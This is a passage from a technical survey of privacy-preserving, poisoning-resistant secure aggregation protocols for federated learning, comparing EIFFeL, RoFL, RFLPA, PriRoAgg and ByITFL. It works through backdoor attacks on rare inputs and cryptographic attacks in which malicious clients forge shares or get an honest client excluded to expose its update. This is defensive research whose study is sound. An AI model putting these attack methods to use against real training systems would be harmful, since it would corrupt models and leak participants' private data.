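| 200 | 7.0 | 12.8× |
| 250 | 10.4 | 18.5× |

EIFFeL's advantage over BREA grows because BREA's clients process every pair of updates. These times were measured with an optimisation that skips checking the proof shares. It makes EIFFeL 2.3 times faster but slightly increases the chance of an error.

A thousand coordinates is very few for a model update. With 100 clients and 10,000 coordinates, each client transfers 132 megabytes. Most of this is check strings, because each client downloads eleven commitments for every coordinate of every other client's update. The amount grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so an update with 1.6 million parameters would require about 21 gigabytes per client. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed the updates in their training experiments by random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles.

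The EIFFeL paper tests four predicates against seven attacks, using image classifiers trained on four datasets with 100 clients per round. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, classifiers trained with EIFFeL were about as accurate as those trained by applying the same predicate to unprotected updates. On CIFAR-10 photographs, compressing 273,000 parameters to 10,000 coordinates lowered accuracy by about 7 per cent.

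RoFL can handle larger updates, but slowly. For 262,000 parameters and a bound on each coordinate, a client needed 154 seconds to create its proof and sent 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. The time fell to 9 seconds when the server checked only a random subset of coordinates, picked after the client had committed to all of them. This check almost certainly catches an update that breaks the bound in at least 0.5 per cent of its coordinates, but it might miss one that breaks the bound in fewer.

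### A valid update can carry a backdoor

The definition guarantees that every update in the sum passes the test, so it protects the model only from updates that the test rejects. A *backdoor* makes a model misclassify certain inputs while working normally on the rest, and an update that creates one may have no larger a norm than an honest update. EIFFeL's experiments included two backdoors, one that made the model classify the digit 7 as a 1 and one that made it classify green cars as birds.

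Lycklama and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the target the attacker chooses. They trained on digits from 3,383 clients, 30 per round, and on CIFAR-10 photographs split among 100 clients, 40 per round. Without a norm bound, one malicious client could install a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable bound prevented this single-round attack even when the attacker knew the bound and adapted to it.

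They then let one malicious client take part in every round, with the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the updates. The success rate stayed below 10 per cent for backdoors on common inputs, the same ordinary sevens and green cars that EIFFeL's experiments used, but was higher for backdoors on rare inputs. After 75 rounds, the model classified half of the European-style sevens, which have a horizontal bar, as ones, and after 500 rounds it classified half of the photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Honest clients rarely have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. Adding a small pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, so backdoors on those images also succeeded.

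No norm bound can prevent this attack without also stopping the model from learning unusual but genuine examples. Training normally on mislabelled data was similarly effective, so the attacker does not have to manipulate its update. EIFFeL's integrity theorem still holds during such an attack.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider norm bounds worthwhile, because in a large deployment the server picks clients at random and an attacker would need to control more than 1 per cent of all devices to take part continuously. Their argument is convincing for a system with millions of phones, but in a group of 50 hospitals that all join every round, an attacker would have the continuous access that the backdoor needs.

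### What the test result reveals

Everyone can see on the bulletin board whether a client's update passed. This reveals nothing if an honest client's update is valid, because the definition already assumes that it is. But an honest client with unusual data may submit an invalid update, and the proof system guarantees secrecy only for valid inputs.

A failed test can reveal much more than the fact that it failed. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, a client with x = 5 would produce the output 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, which the server decodes from public shares. No other x gives 60 modulo 101, so everyone learns the client's value. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend this kind of output because it keeps circuits small, and justify it by assuming that honest inputs pass.

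A client can avoid this by testing its update privately and not taking part if it fails. Its absence then suggests that its data are unusual, and a pattern of absences under changing thresholds would reveal more. The model also never learns from that client. For norm bounds, Lycklama and colleagues use a better method, in which honest clients scale down their updates to meet the bound. All honest clients then pass, so the result reveals nothing about them, although too tight a bound slows training. Clients have no similarly harmless way to adjust their updates for tests that compare an update's direction with a reference.

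### RFLPA: a weight for each update

Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), in *RFLPA*, replaced the pass mark with a weight. The server computes a reference update from about 200 clean examples of its own, and clients scale their updates to the same length as the reference. Each update's weight, called its trust score, is the cosine of the angle between it and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the third update, which points in the opposite direction to the reference, has no influence, and the weighted average is (0.71, 0).

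RFLPA packs several coordinates into each polynomial, as ByzSecAgg does. Multiplying packed shares would give the server a separate product for each position in the pack, so the clients reshare these products among themselves and add them up before the server sees anything. With 1.6 million parameters, a client transfers about 82.5 megabytes per round whether there are 300 clients or 600, whereas BREA needs 1.9 to 3.8 gigabytes. Mai and colleagues did not compare RFLPA with EIFFeL.

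Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of clients sending large random updates. RFLPA reached 69 per cent accuracy, while ordinary averaging reached 13 per cent. Without attackers, RFLPA reached 74 per cent and ordinary averaging 76 per cent. RFLPA also withstood two backdoors triggered by patterns added to images. They did not test backdoors on naturally rare inputs, which had defeated the norm bound.

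These attackers poisoned their updates but followed the protocol. If they also sent false shares, Mai and colleagues' condition for error correction would allow at most 29 of them among 100 clients, and fewer with dropouts. The commitments offer little protection against inconsistent shares. They are secure only if nobody knows the secret number behind them, but in RFLPA each client generates this number for its own commitments. A malicious client can use it to make any false share pass the check.

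RFLPA's privacy theorem permits more leakage than EIFFeL's definition. The simulator receives every client's trust score as well as the aggregate, so in each round the server may learn how closely each update aligns with the reference direction. The protocol reveals even more than the theorem permits, because the server decodes each cosine before replacing negative values with zero. It can therefore distinguish a client at −0.1 from one at −0.9, although the simulator receives a trust score of 0 for both. Among honest clients, those with unusual data are the most likely to have negative cosines, and so lose the most privacy.

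## PriRoAgg: one definition of integrity and privacy for any robust rule

EIFFeL tests each update separately, so it cannot use information about how the clients' updates are distributed. PriRoAgg (Hou et al., revised version accepted May 2025) gives the server such information. Each client applies an agreed function φ to its update, the protocol reveals the sum of all clients' results, and the server computes the robust rule from this sum. The designer chooses φ to suit the rule, so one definition and one protocol can serve many rules.

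### The two definitions

Let x₁, …, x_N be the clients' updates, Ω the robust rule, and x_Ω its output on the plaintext updates. A protocol satisfies *aggregated privacy* if it reveals nothing to the adversary except the sum Σ φ_Ω(x_i) over all N clients. In ordinary secure aggregation, φ_Ω(x_i) = x_i.

*Secure robust aggregation* combines this with integrity. If x_agg is the protocol's output, integrity requires

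Pr[‖x_agg − x_Ω‖ < τ] ≥ 1 − negl(κ)

for any small constant τ > 0. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the output must lie within distance τ of the plaintext result.

For privacy, let U_M be the malicious clients, of whom there are at most T, and U_H the honest ones. For every algorithm A that runs the malicious clients and also sees everything the semi-honest server sees, there must be an efficient simulator S such that

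REAL_Π(A, {x_i : i ∈ U_H}, {x_i : i ∈ U_M}) ≈ S(Ω, {x_i : i ∈ U_M}, Σ φ_Ω(x_i)).

REAL_Π is the joint view of the malicious clients and the server in a run of the protocol Π. The simulator receives the rule because it is public, the malicious clients' inputs because the adversary already has them, and the sum because the protocol reveals it.

Hou and colleagues describe this sum as the minimum that a robust protocol has to reveal, but they don't prove a lower bound. How much the sum reveals depends on φ. Suppose two honest clients hold the numbers 3 and 8, and φ(x) = (x, x²). The server learns the totals 11 and 73, and only 3 and 8 fit both. With N clients, the sums of the first N powers reveal every number, though not who sent it, and the protocol would still satisfy aggregated privacy. A general multi-party computation could reveal less by computing all of Ω and disclosing only its output,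 but it would be much less efficient.

The sum also limits which rules are practical. To compute a median for each coordinate, φ could mark the client's value in a histogram, but with values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.001, this takes 2,001 counters per coordinate. *PRoVeFL* (2026) covers rules that involve sorting, pairwise comparison and cosine similarity, including Krum and a trimmed mean. It uses several servers and multi-key homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data encrypted under different clients' keys.

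### A semi-honest server that may collude

Hou and colleagues regard a semi-honest server that colludes with malicious clients as the strongest threat model in use for single-server protocols. They include collusion because malicious clients could choose messages that make the total reveal more about an honest client to the server. They assume that the server itself follows the protocol, and call it "extremely challenging" to handle one that deviates in the single-server setting. They consider EIFFeL and RoFL, which claim stronger security, to be secure only against a semi-honest server as well, because newer attacks let a server extract data by sending clients inconsistent models.

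### What the integrity condition compares

The integrity condition has to allow for rounding, because clients round their updates when converting them to a finite field. Suppose ten clients each hold 0.0005 and independently round it to 0 or 0.001 with equal probability. The true sum is 0.005, and the rounded sum equals it only if exactly five clients round up, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent. Otherwise the error is at least 0.001. For τ = 0.001, the condition therefore fails about three times out of four, whatever the security parameter κ.

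A finer scale would reduce the error, but κ does not set the scale. Hou and colleagues chose a scale between 1,000 and 10,000 steps per unit in their experiments because the models then performed as well as without rounding. The definition would work if it compared the output with Ω applied to the rounded updates. The two should then agree exactly, and the effect of rounding on learning would be a separate question.

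The condition is also unclear about which updates Ω receives. If a malicious client sends inconsistent shares, different groups of recipients would reconstruct different updates, so there is no single x_i. If the protocol excludes that client, the protocol's output should match Ω applied to the remaining updates, which may be far from Ω applied to all N. EIFFeL's definition avoids both problems by referring to a set of accepted clients that includes every honest one. PriRoAgg's definition could do the same and define each accepted client's input as the update that its shares determine.

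### Why one trusted party guarantees more

With semi-honest parties, separate requirements for correctness and privacy were enough for a sum. Lindell explains that this is because the algorithm trying to distinguish the simulated view from the real one has all the inputs and can compute the correct output itself. Malicious parties may replace their inputs, and then it matters whether x_i refers to the original input or the replacement.

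Suppose clients 1 and 2 hold 5 and 9, and client 3 originally holds 0. In a badly designed protocol, client 3 might copy client 1's encrypted message and reverse its sign, thus submitting −5 without knowing it. The total is then 5 + 9 − 5 = 9, which is client 2's input. If the simulator receives the submitted value, −5, and the total, 9, it can reproduce the view, so the protocol counts as private despite this leak. The protocol correctly fails the definition if the simulator instead receives client 3's original value, 0, and the corresponding total, 14, because it then cannot produce the 9.

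Privacy therefore requires x₃ to be the original value, but integrity requires it to be the submitted value, because otherwise every protocol would fail as soon as a client poisoned its update. The two values need separate symbols.

Lindell calls the missing property independence of inputs and illustrates it with a sealed-bid auction, in which a cheating bidder must not be able to bid exactly one dollar more than an honest one. An ideal functionality like Guo's for VeriFL guarantees this property because the trusted party collects the inputs before it reveals anything about them. PriRoAgg prevents the copying in the example, since each pair of clients has its own key for authenticated encryption and a copied message would not decrypt. But the protocol's repeated round gives malicious clients another way to adjust their contribution based on the honest total.

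### Lagrange coding

PriRoAgg shares updates using the method in *Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018). Like ByzSecAgg, it packs K pieces of an update into one polynomial, so each share is only 1/K as long as the update. ByzSecAgg stores the pieces as the polynomial's coefficients, whereas Lagrange coding stores them as its values at agreed points. A client takes the polynomial of degree K + T − 1 that passes through its K pieces and T random vectors at these points, and gives each client the polynomial's value at another point.

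For example, with K = 2, T = 1 and arithmetic modulo 101, a client with the update (3, 2) picks a random number, here 7, and finds the quadratic through the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 7), which is 3t² − 10t + 10. Four clients receive its values at t = 4, 5, 6 and 7 as their shares, which are 18, 35, 58 and 87. Any three shares determine the polynomial and hence the update, while a single share reveals nothing about the update, as in Shamir's scheme.

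Clients can add shares of different updates, which gives shares of a polynomial that passes through the sums of the pieces. They can also multiply shares. Squaring a polynomial that passes through 3 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2 gives one that passes through 9 and 4 at the same points, so every piece keeps its own position. ByzSecAgg needed a second sharing in reverse order because coefficients mix when polynomials are multiplied.

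Yu and colleagues proved that one can evaluate any polynomial function f on such shares if

(K + T − 1)·deg f + S + 2A + 1 ≤ N,

where S is the number of missing results, A is the number of false ones, and deg f is the degree of f. For multilinear functions, no scheme with linear encoding does better. A sum has degree 1, so the condition becomes S + 2A ≤ N − K − T.

Hou and colleagues set T to 30 per cent of the clients and K = 0.7N − 1, which gives K = 6 for 10 clients and K = 27 for 40. In both cases K + T = N − 1, so S + 2A can be at most 1, which means the server can tolerate one missing share but cannot correct a false one.

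Two malicious clients can even change the result without being noticed. In the example with four clients, where K + T is also N − 1, suppose the clients at t = 6 and t = 7 report 60 and 93 instead of 58 and 87. All four shares then lie on 4t² − 19t + 30, and the server decodes (15, 8) instead of (3, 2). This works because the malicious clients added (t − 4)(t − 5), which is zero at the honest clients' points, to their shares. They did not need to know the honest shares. The example uses T = 1 to keep the numbers small, but any two clients can carry out the same attack with 10 clients and T = 3, or with 40 clients and T = 12. PriRoAgg as configured in the experiments therefore does not meet the integrity condition.

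To correct T false shares, K must be at most N − 3T, which is 1 for 10 clients and 4 for 40. The server could instead multiply the clients' public commitments and check each reported total against the product. This would expose false totals even for large K, but the protocol does not include this check.

### Three rounds and a possible repeat

After a set-up phase for keys and public parameters, PriRoAgg works as follows:

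1. **Share.** Each client trains the model, rounds its update and sends encrypted shares of it to the others. It also shares a proof, of the same type as in EIFFeL, that it computed φ correctly, and publishes commitments to everything it shared.
2. **Check and add.** Each client checks its shares against the commitments. It sends the server a list of clients whose shares failed, its share of the test value σ for each client's proof, and its shares of two totals, one for the circuit outputs and one for the updates.
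3. **Decode.** The server decodes the test values and the totals. It excludes a client that more than T others have accused, that has accused more than T others, whose test value is not zero, or whose share of a total turns out to be wrong. If there is nobody to exclude, it computes the robust rule. If it would have to exclude more than T clients, it aborts. Otherwise, the remaining clients repeat step 2 without the excluded ones.

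When all clients follow the protocol, this order takes one round fewer than checking before adding up. But if step 2 is repeated, the server obtains two totals.

In the earlier example, the three clients have the inputs 5, 9 and 20, and client 3 is malicious. The first total is 34. If the server excludes client 3, the second total is 14. Client 3 already knew its own input, 20, so the server and client 3 together could have calculated 14 from the first total. The same holds whenever all the excluded clients are malicious.

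Suppose instead that client 2, which is honest, loses its connection after sharing its update. If the server excludes it, the second total is 25, and the difference of 9 is client 2's input. The server does not need to exclude it, because the other clients already hold shares of its update. They can leave the update in the total, and the server can treat client 2's message as a missing share. PriRoAgg has no separate category for honest dropouts, so an implementation would have to add this rule.

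Malicious clients can also deliberately get an honest client excluded. Suppose K is small enough for the server to locate false shares. A malicious client sends a bad share to client 1 and good shares to everyone else. Client 1 reports this, but a single accusation has no effect. Client 1's share of the total now includes the bad share, so the decoder identifies client 1 as the source of the error, and the server excludes it. After the repeat, the server subtracts the second total from the first and obtains client 1's update.

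For the larger K used in the experiments, two malicious clients can do the same by adding matching errors to their shares of client 1's test value, so that the value appears non-zero. The server follows the protocol in both attacks, so the privacy definition covers this adversary.

EIFFeL avoids both attacks by making clients publish disputed shares and by settling who is excluded before anyone sends a share of the sum. If PriRoAgg withheld the totals until the exclusions were final, the server would see only one total, so excluding an honest client would not reveal its update.

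The repeat also breaks independence of inputs. Suppose three malicious clients share the values 1, 2 and 4 in some coordinate. In step 2 they can wait until the server has the honest clients' messages, then use these to calculate the honest total. Each can then choose whether to get itself excluded by accusing more than T others, so together they can contribute any whole number from 0 to 7, chosen to suit the honest total. Separate conditions for integrity and privacy would not rule this out, because the output is still correct for the clients that remain and the view contains nothing about honest inputs except their sum. In Guo's functionality, by contrast, the server fixes the set of clients before the trusted party reveals the sum.

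### Voting on signs

The first of PriRoAgg's two rules defends against backdoors and comes from *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020). They assume that malicious updates push at least some coordinates in a different direction than honest updates do. For each coordinate, every client votes +1 or −1 according to the sign of its update. If the absolute value of the total vote is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the aggregated update to that coordinate. Otherwise it applies the update with its sign reversed.

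In PriRoAgg, φ(x) consists of x and the sign of each coordinate, written as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The server learns the sum of the updates and the number of positive signs for each coordinate. It keeps the sum for a coordinate if at least θ = T + 1 clients have the same sign there.

Suppose four honest clients hold the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 in some coordinate, and a malicious client holds −4. The honest values add up to 0.5, but the sum of all five is −3.5. Three clients vote positive and two vote negative. With T = 1 the threshold is 2, and the larger camp has 3 members, so the server keeps −3.5. The rule prescribes this output, so a protocol that produces it has perfect integrity. The definition guarantees that the protocol computes Ω faithfully, but it doesn't guarantee that Ω limits the attacker's influence.

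Here Ω does not limit it at all. The larger of two camps contains at least half the clients, so it always has at least T + 1 members if T is less than N/2. For example, with 10 clients and T = 3, the larger camp has at least 5 members and the threshold is 4. The server therefore never reverses a sign, so the rule as printed is the same as adding up the updates.

The original rule instead adds votes of +1 and −1, so the total in the example is 3 − 2 = 1. Ozdayi and colleagues allow θ to range from one more than the number of malicious clients to the number of honest clients, here from 2 to 4. A total of 1 is below this range, so the server reverses the sign of the sum, giving 3.5. To pass the same test, the larger camp would need at least (N + T + 1)/2 members, which means 4 out of 5 clients, 7 out of 10, or 27 out of 40 with T = 12.

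Even the original rule mainly restricts the direction in which an attacker can push the result. With θ = 2 and the same four honest values, an attacker can send −a, which causes a reversal and makes the result a − 0.5, or send +a, which makes it a + 0.5. It can therefore force any result above −0.5 but none below. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest combining the rule with a bound on the length of each update to limit the size as well.

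A threshold also magnifies rounding errors. Suppose θ = 3 and five clients hold 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.0003. The total vote is 3, so the server keeps the sum of 0.5003. If clients round to multiples of 0.001, the last value becomes 0 with probability 0.7 and no longer counts as a vote. The total then falls to 2, below θ, and the output changes to −0.5. At any scale, a value close enough to zero can cause such a jump, so the rounding alone gives no error bound τ for this rule.

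### One step towards the geometric median

The other rule is meant to resist poisoned updates that degrade the whole model. The *geometric median* of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. An attacker with less than half the total weight cannot move it arbitrarily far.

In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) approximate the geometric median by repeated weighted averages. The method starts from a point z. Each client calculates its distance to z and uses the inverse as its weight, so clients farther from z count less. To avoid dividing by zero, any distance below a small number ν is replaced by ν. The weighted average becomes the new z. Each step needs only one secure aggregation, and Pillutla and colleagues found that three steps were enough in practice.

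Their method assumes that clients calculate their weights honestly, so they exclude Byzantine clients from their claims and say that such clients would require additional protection, such as secure hardware. PriRoAgg uses proofs for this protection. Each client shares its update and its weight ω_i = 1/‖x_i‖ and proves that the two match. The server learns the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights, and divides the first by the second.

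This is a single step that starts from z = 0, without the minimum distance ν. It handles very large updates well. In the earlier example, a malicious client's −54 pulls the average of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 down to −10. Here the weights are 1, 0.91, 1.11, 1 and 0.019, and the weighted average is 3/4.04, or about 0.74.

But a very small update receives a very large weight. If the malicious client sends 0.001, its weight is 1,000 and the result is 5/1,004, or about 0.005. A single client has nearly halted the model's training, even though the true geometric median is still 1.0. The client can prove its weight honestly, because 1,000 is the correct weight for its update. An honest client whose data the model already fits well could have the same effect by accident. The guarantee for the geometric median does not extend to this single step.

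Pillutla and colleagues used ν = 10⁻⁶ for numerical stability, but this allows weights of up to a million and so would not prevent the attack. A minimum close to the length of a typical update would prevent it. With ν = 0.5, the malicious client's weight would be 2 and the result about 0.66.

The weight check also has a gap. Each client proves that it correctly computed e_i = (1 − ω_i‖x_i‖)², which is zero for a correct weight, but the server checks only that the e_i add up to zero. In a finite field, unlike in the real numbers, nonzero squares can add up to zero. Modulo 101, for example, 1² + 10² = 101 ≡ 0. One malicious client can choose ω‖x‖ = 0, which gives e = 1, while another chooses ω‖x‖ = −9, which gives e = 10² = 100. The check passes, and the second client's weighted update has length 9 and points opposite to its original update, whereas each honest client contributes a vector of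 length 1. The server could prevent this by decoding each e_i separately, which would reveal nothing about honest clients because their e_i should all be zero.

An exact check is also too strict for rounded numbers. Scaling the update (1, 1) to length 1 gives coordinates of 1/√2, which no multiple of 0.001 equals exactly, so an honest client would fail. A working version would have to accept a small range of values, which requires a larger circuit.

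### The privacy proofs

Hou and colleagues prove one theorem for each rule. Both theorems concern privacy, and there is none for integrity.

The proofs are hybrid arguments with three changes. As in the proof for masked sums, the simulator first replaces the honest clients' agreed keys with random ones. It then replaces their updates with invented ones that have the same sum of φ. For the voting rule, it chooses random signs with the correct number of positive votes in each coordinate, then random updates with these signs and the correct total. For the other rule, it chooses weights with the correct sum, then updates whose lengths match these weights and whose weighted sum is correct. Finally, it computes the honest clients' later messages from the invented updates.

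The secrecy of Lagrange coding justifies the second change for the shares, since the malicious clients hold at most T of them. It does not cover the commitments, which PriRoAgg takes from ByzSecAgg and which contain no randomness. The invented updates have the correct sum, so the product of the honest clients' commitments is also correct, unlike in EIFFeL's proof. But an algorithm that has the real inputs can compute each client's commitment and detect that the simulated one differs. Hou and colleagues rely on the hardness of discrete logarithms, which, as in VeriFL and BREA, does not stop an attacker from testing guesses about an update.

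The proofs also do not cover the repeated round. The simulator receives a single sum over all clients, so it cannot reproduce a run in which the server sees a second sum that excludes client 1. The attacks described above reveal an update that the definition protects, so they show a flaw in the protocol as well as in the proof.

Clients generate their Beaver triples, the random numbers that hide values during a multiplication, in a one-time set-up phase. If a client used the same random number a to hide y in one training round and y′ in the next, the others would see y − a and y′ − a and could calculate y − y′. The set-up must therefore provide new triples for every multiplication throughout training, or clients must generate more later.

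Blinded commitments, fresh triples and a single total would deal with these problems without changing the basic design. The integrity claim needs more work, because choosing K so that the server can correct false shares also makes the protocol less efficient.

### Accuracy and cost

Hou and colleagues trained image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 10 clients and on CIFAR-10 with 40. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the clients were malicious, and all clients' data came from the same distribution unless stated otherwise. Training lasted 500 rounds, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy under six poisoning attacks. Without an attack, ordinary aggregation reached 93.8 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 79.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

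| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum (BREA, ByzSecAgg) | 89.4–89.9 | 12.6–15.4 |
| Norm bound (EIFFeL) | 68.5–93.3 | 75.5–77.9 |
| Bound on each coordinate (RoFL) | 92.3–93.4 | 11.8–27.8 |
| PriRoAgg | 92.2–93.6 | 78.6–79.5 |

PriRoAgg was the most consistent across attacks and datasets, but the size of its lead is less certain. Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to random guessing even when the attackers only added Gaussian noise, which a distance-based rule should detect easily. On the same dataset, So et al. reported accuracy close to that of ordinary averaging for BREA, so Multi-Krum's low accuracy may depend on how the experiment was set up.

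In three of the six attacks, the attacker knew all the honest updates and adapted its own to them. In all six, the attacker changed only the updates, not the cryptographic messages, and never sent tiny updates to exploit the weights. The experiments therefore do not test the protocol's weaknesses.

PriRoAgg used the voting rule against backdoors. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded on 94.4 per cent of the test images without a defence, on all of them under the norm bound and on none with PriRoAgg. On CIFAR-10, PriRoAgg reduced the success rate from 62 per cent to 13 per cent for a fixed trigger pattern and to 12 per cent for a more advanced attack. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1 percentage point. The rule as printed has the same effect as no defence and could not have produced these results, so the experiments probably used a different threshold.

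The original experiments support this. With 4 malicious clients out of 40 and θ = 8, Ozdayi and colleagues reduced the success rate of a trigger-pattern backdoor from 100 to 0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 89 to 9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Taking the median of each coordinate did not help on Fashion-MNIST. They also found that their rule slows training, and suggest using it only when the model has almost converged or there is reason to suspect an attack.

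They did not test backdoors on ordinary images without a trigger, arguing that such attacks need greatly enlarged updates, which a norm bound would stop. Lycklama and colleagues later found that backdoors on rare images work without enlarged updates. PriRoAgg's tests also used added triggers, so it is unclear how well the rule handles backdoors on naturally rare inputs.

PriRoAgg's main efficiency advantage is its shorter shares. With d coordinates, a client sends about Nd/K field elements in shares, which is about 1.5 times the size of the update for 40 clients and K = 27. EIFFeL's communication per client grows in proportion to NTd, mostly because it commits to each coordinate separately. Packing also makes PriRoAgg's proofs more efficient. Both rules treat all coordinates the same way, so a client can pack K coordinates into one polynomial and prove them all together.

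Hou and colleagues measured running times on a single machine, with 10 clients and only 1,000 coordinates by default. PriRoAgg was faster than their own implementation of EIFFeL, especially with many clients, which allow a larger K.

These savings require a K too large for the server to correct false shares. If it has to correct T of them, K can be at most 4 for 40 clients, and the shares grow from 1.5 times the size of the update to 10 times. For 10 clients, K can only be 1, so packing saves nothing. K can be larger when a smaller proportion of clients is malicious. With 100 clients, if T and the number of false shares are both 10, K can be 70, and a client sends about 1.4 times the size of its update.

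## ByITFL: privacy against adversaries with unlimited computing power

An adversary with enough computing power could open the commitments in BREA, EIFFeL and PriRoAgg and read the updates behind them. Xia and colleagues designed ByITFL in 2024 to rule this out. It hides updates by secret sharing alone, so its privacy does not depend on any problem being hard to solve. A variant, *LoByITFL* (2024), requires far less communication but needs a trusted party for set-up. In 2025, Xia and colleagues revised both protocols and strengthened the privacy definition.

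### Privacy as independence

The mutual information I(X; Y | Z) measures how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, and then no amount of computation can extract anything new about X from Y. ByITFL's definition requires, in every round, that

I(u_H; M_T, M_0 | u_T, u_0, D_T, D_0, w, ν) = 0.

Here u_H stands for the honest clients' updates, M_T for the messages that up to t colluding clients receive, and M_0 for the messages the server receives. The terms after the bar are what the adversary may know anyway:

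- **u_T and u_0** are the colluding clients' own updates and an update that the server computes itself.
- **D_T and D_0** are the datasets behind those updates. They may resemble the honest clients' data and so give hints about it.
- **w** is the current global model, which everyone has.
- **ν** is the aggregate, which the server is meant to learn.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) traces a similar condition for plain sums back to Zhao and Sun.

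The 2024 version of ByITFL had one condition for the colluding clients and another for the server, which together are weaker than the joint formula. If the server receives x + r and a client holds the uniformly random mask r, neither alone learns anything about x, but together they can compute it. The joint formula excludes this leak.

### From independence to simulation

When all parties follow the protocol, independence means that the messages have the same distribution for all honest updates compatible with the terms after the bar. A simulator that knows those terms can therefore draw messages from exactly that distribution, provided the formula holds for every possible distribution of updates.

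*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Two-Party Secure Function Evaluation* (Crépeau, Savvides and colleagues, 2006) proved an equivalence of this kind for two parties, but left open how long the simulator takes to run. This is a minor concern in ByITFL, because the simulator mostly needs random shares that fit the output.

They also found that earlier definitions were flawed because they left out a cheating party's random choice. ByITFL's formula has a similar gap, since M_T contains only received messages. If a colluding client draws r itself and receives x + r, the message alone is independent of x, but the client can subtract r to recover x. The proof by Xia and colleagues includes the colluders' own random values, so only the formula needs correcting.

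An attacker who chooses its messages can also distort the result. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2012), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Three-Party Computation with One Corrupted Party*, illustrate this with a protocol for squared distances much like BREA's. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number from 0 to 2 and share it modulo 5, and Charlie decodes the squared difference from three product shares. The result should be 0, 1 or 4. If Alice replaces her last message with a random number, Charlie may decode 2 or 3, which she could not have caused by changing her input. A condition on the parties' views alone does not rule out this attack, because nobody learns more than they should.

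Wang and colleagues therefore require an effective input for the attacker. The output must be the correct function of this effective input, which must be independent of the honest party's input given the attacker's original input. ByITFL's formula contains no effective inputs. Its proof also assumes that D_T and w determine u_T, which is false for a client that invents its update. The proof therefore covers only colluders who follow the protocol.

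### A trusted dataset and a polynomial

ByITFL takes its robust rule from *FLTrust* (2020), which uses the same trust scores as RFLPA and calls the server's small, clean dataset the "root dataset". RFLPA reveals the scores to the server, but ByITFL keeps them hidden, which makes it resource-intensive to replace negative cosines with zero.

Xia and colleagues therefore replaced FLTrust's scoring function with a polynomial in the cosine x, which clients can evaluate on shares:

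h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014.

For the three updates in the RFLPA example, with cosines 0.8, 0.6 and −1, the scores are now about 0.76, 0.43 and −0.08. The negative score reverses the third update, which then contributes slightly in the reference direction. Xia and colleagues argue that this is harmless because an attacker would gain more influence by submitting the reversed update.

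The polynomial also gives more weight to updates that align closely with the reference. If honest updates have a cosine of 0.2, each scores 0.077, and a malicious update with a cosine of 0.8 counts as much as ten of them. Under FLTrust's original function, the malicious update would count as much as four. ByITFL makes such an attack easier because the server broadcasts its reference before the clients share their updates. The server could broadcast it afterwards, since clients need the reference only to compute the scores.

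### Checking shares without commitments

To share a secret verifiably, a client uses a random polynomial S(x, y) in two variables. For example, if S = 4 + 3x + 2y + 5xy modulo 11, the secret is S(0, 0) = 4. Client i receives the two lines S(x, i) and S(i, y), and its share is S(i, 0). The shares of clients 1 and 2 are therefore 7 and 10, as in the earlier example. Client 1 receives the lines 6 + 8x and 7 + 7y, and client 2 receives 8 + 2x and 10 + y.

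The lines cross, so every pair of clients can compare values. Client 1 computes S(2, 1) as 6 + 16 = 0, and client 2 computes it as 10 + 1 = 0. Both clients already knew this value, so comparing it reveals nothing new. Client 1's lines give it only three independent equations for the four coefficients, and every secret from 0 to 10 still fits them. If a dealer handed out inconsistent shares, some values would not match, and the clients could resolve the mismatches if fewer than a third of them are malicious.

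Using commitments would not necessarily have ruled out this kind of privacy, because Pedersen's blinded commitments hide their contents perfectly. With these commitments, however, an adversary with unlimited computing power could deal inconsistent shares.

The clients also need private channels. If they encrypt their shares in the usual way, an adversary with unlimited computing power who observes the ciphertexts can recover the shares. Perfect privacy therefore requires separate physical links or truly random keys as long as the messages.

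### One round of ByITFL

1. **Normalise.** Each client scales its update to length 1 and rounds it to multiples of 1/q.
2. **Share.** It splits the update into m pieces, encodes them by Lagrange coding, and shares them verifiably.
3. **Check lengths.** The clients compute shares of each update's squared length, and the server decodes these lengths and excludes clients whose updates are too long or too short.
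4. **Weight.** The clients compute shares of Σ₁, the sum of the trust scores, and Σ₂, the sum of the updates multiplied by their scores. They multiply both by a random number λ that nobody knows.
5. **Aggregate.** The server decodes λΣ₁ and λΣ₂ and divides to obtain ν = Σ₂/Σ₁.

Before the server decodes any product, the clients re-randomise it, which prevents the extra leak found in BREA. Each client secret-shares its share of the product, and the others combine these sub-shares into shares with new random coefficients.

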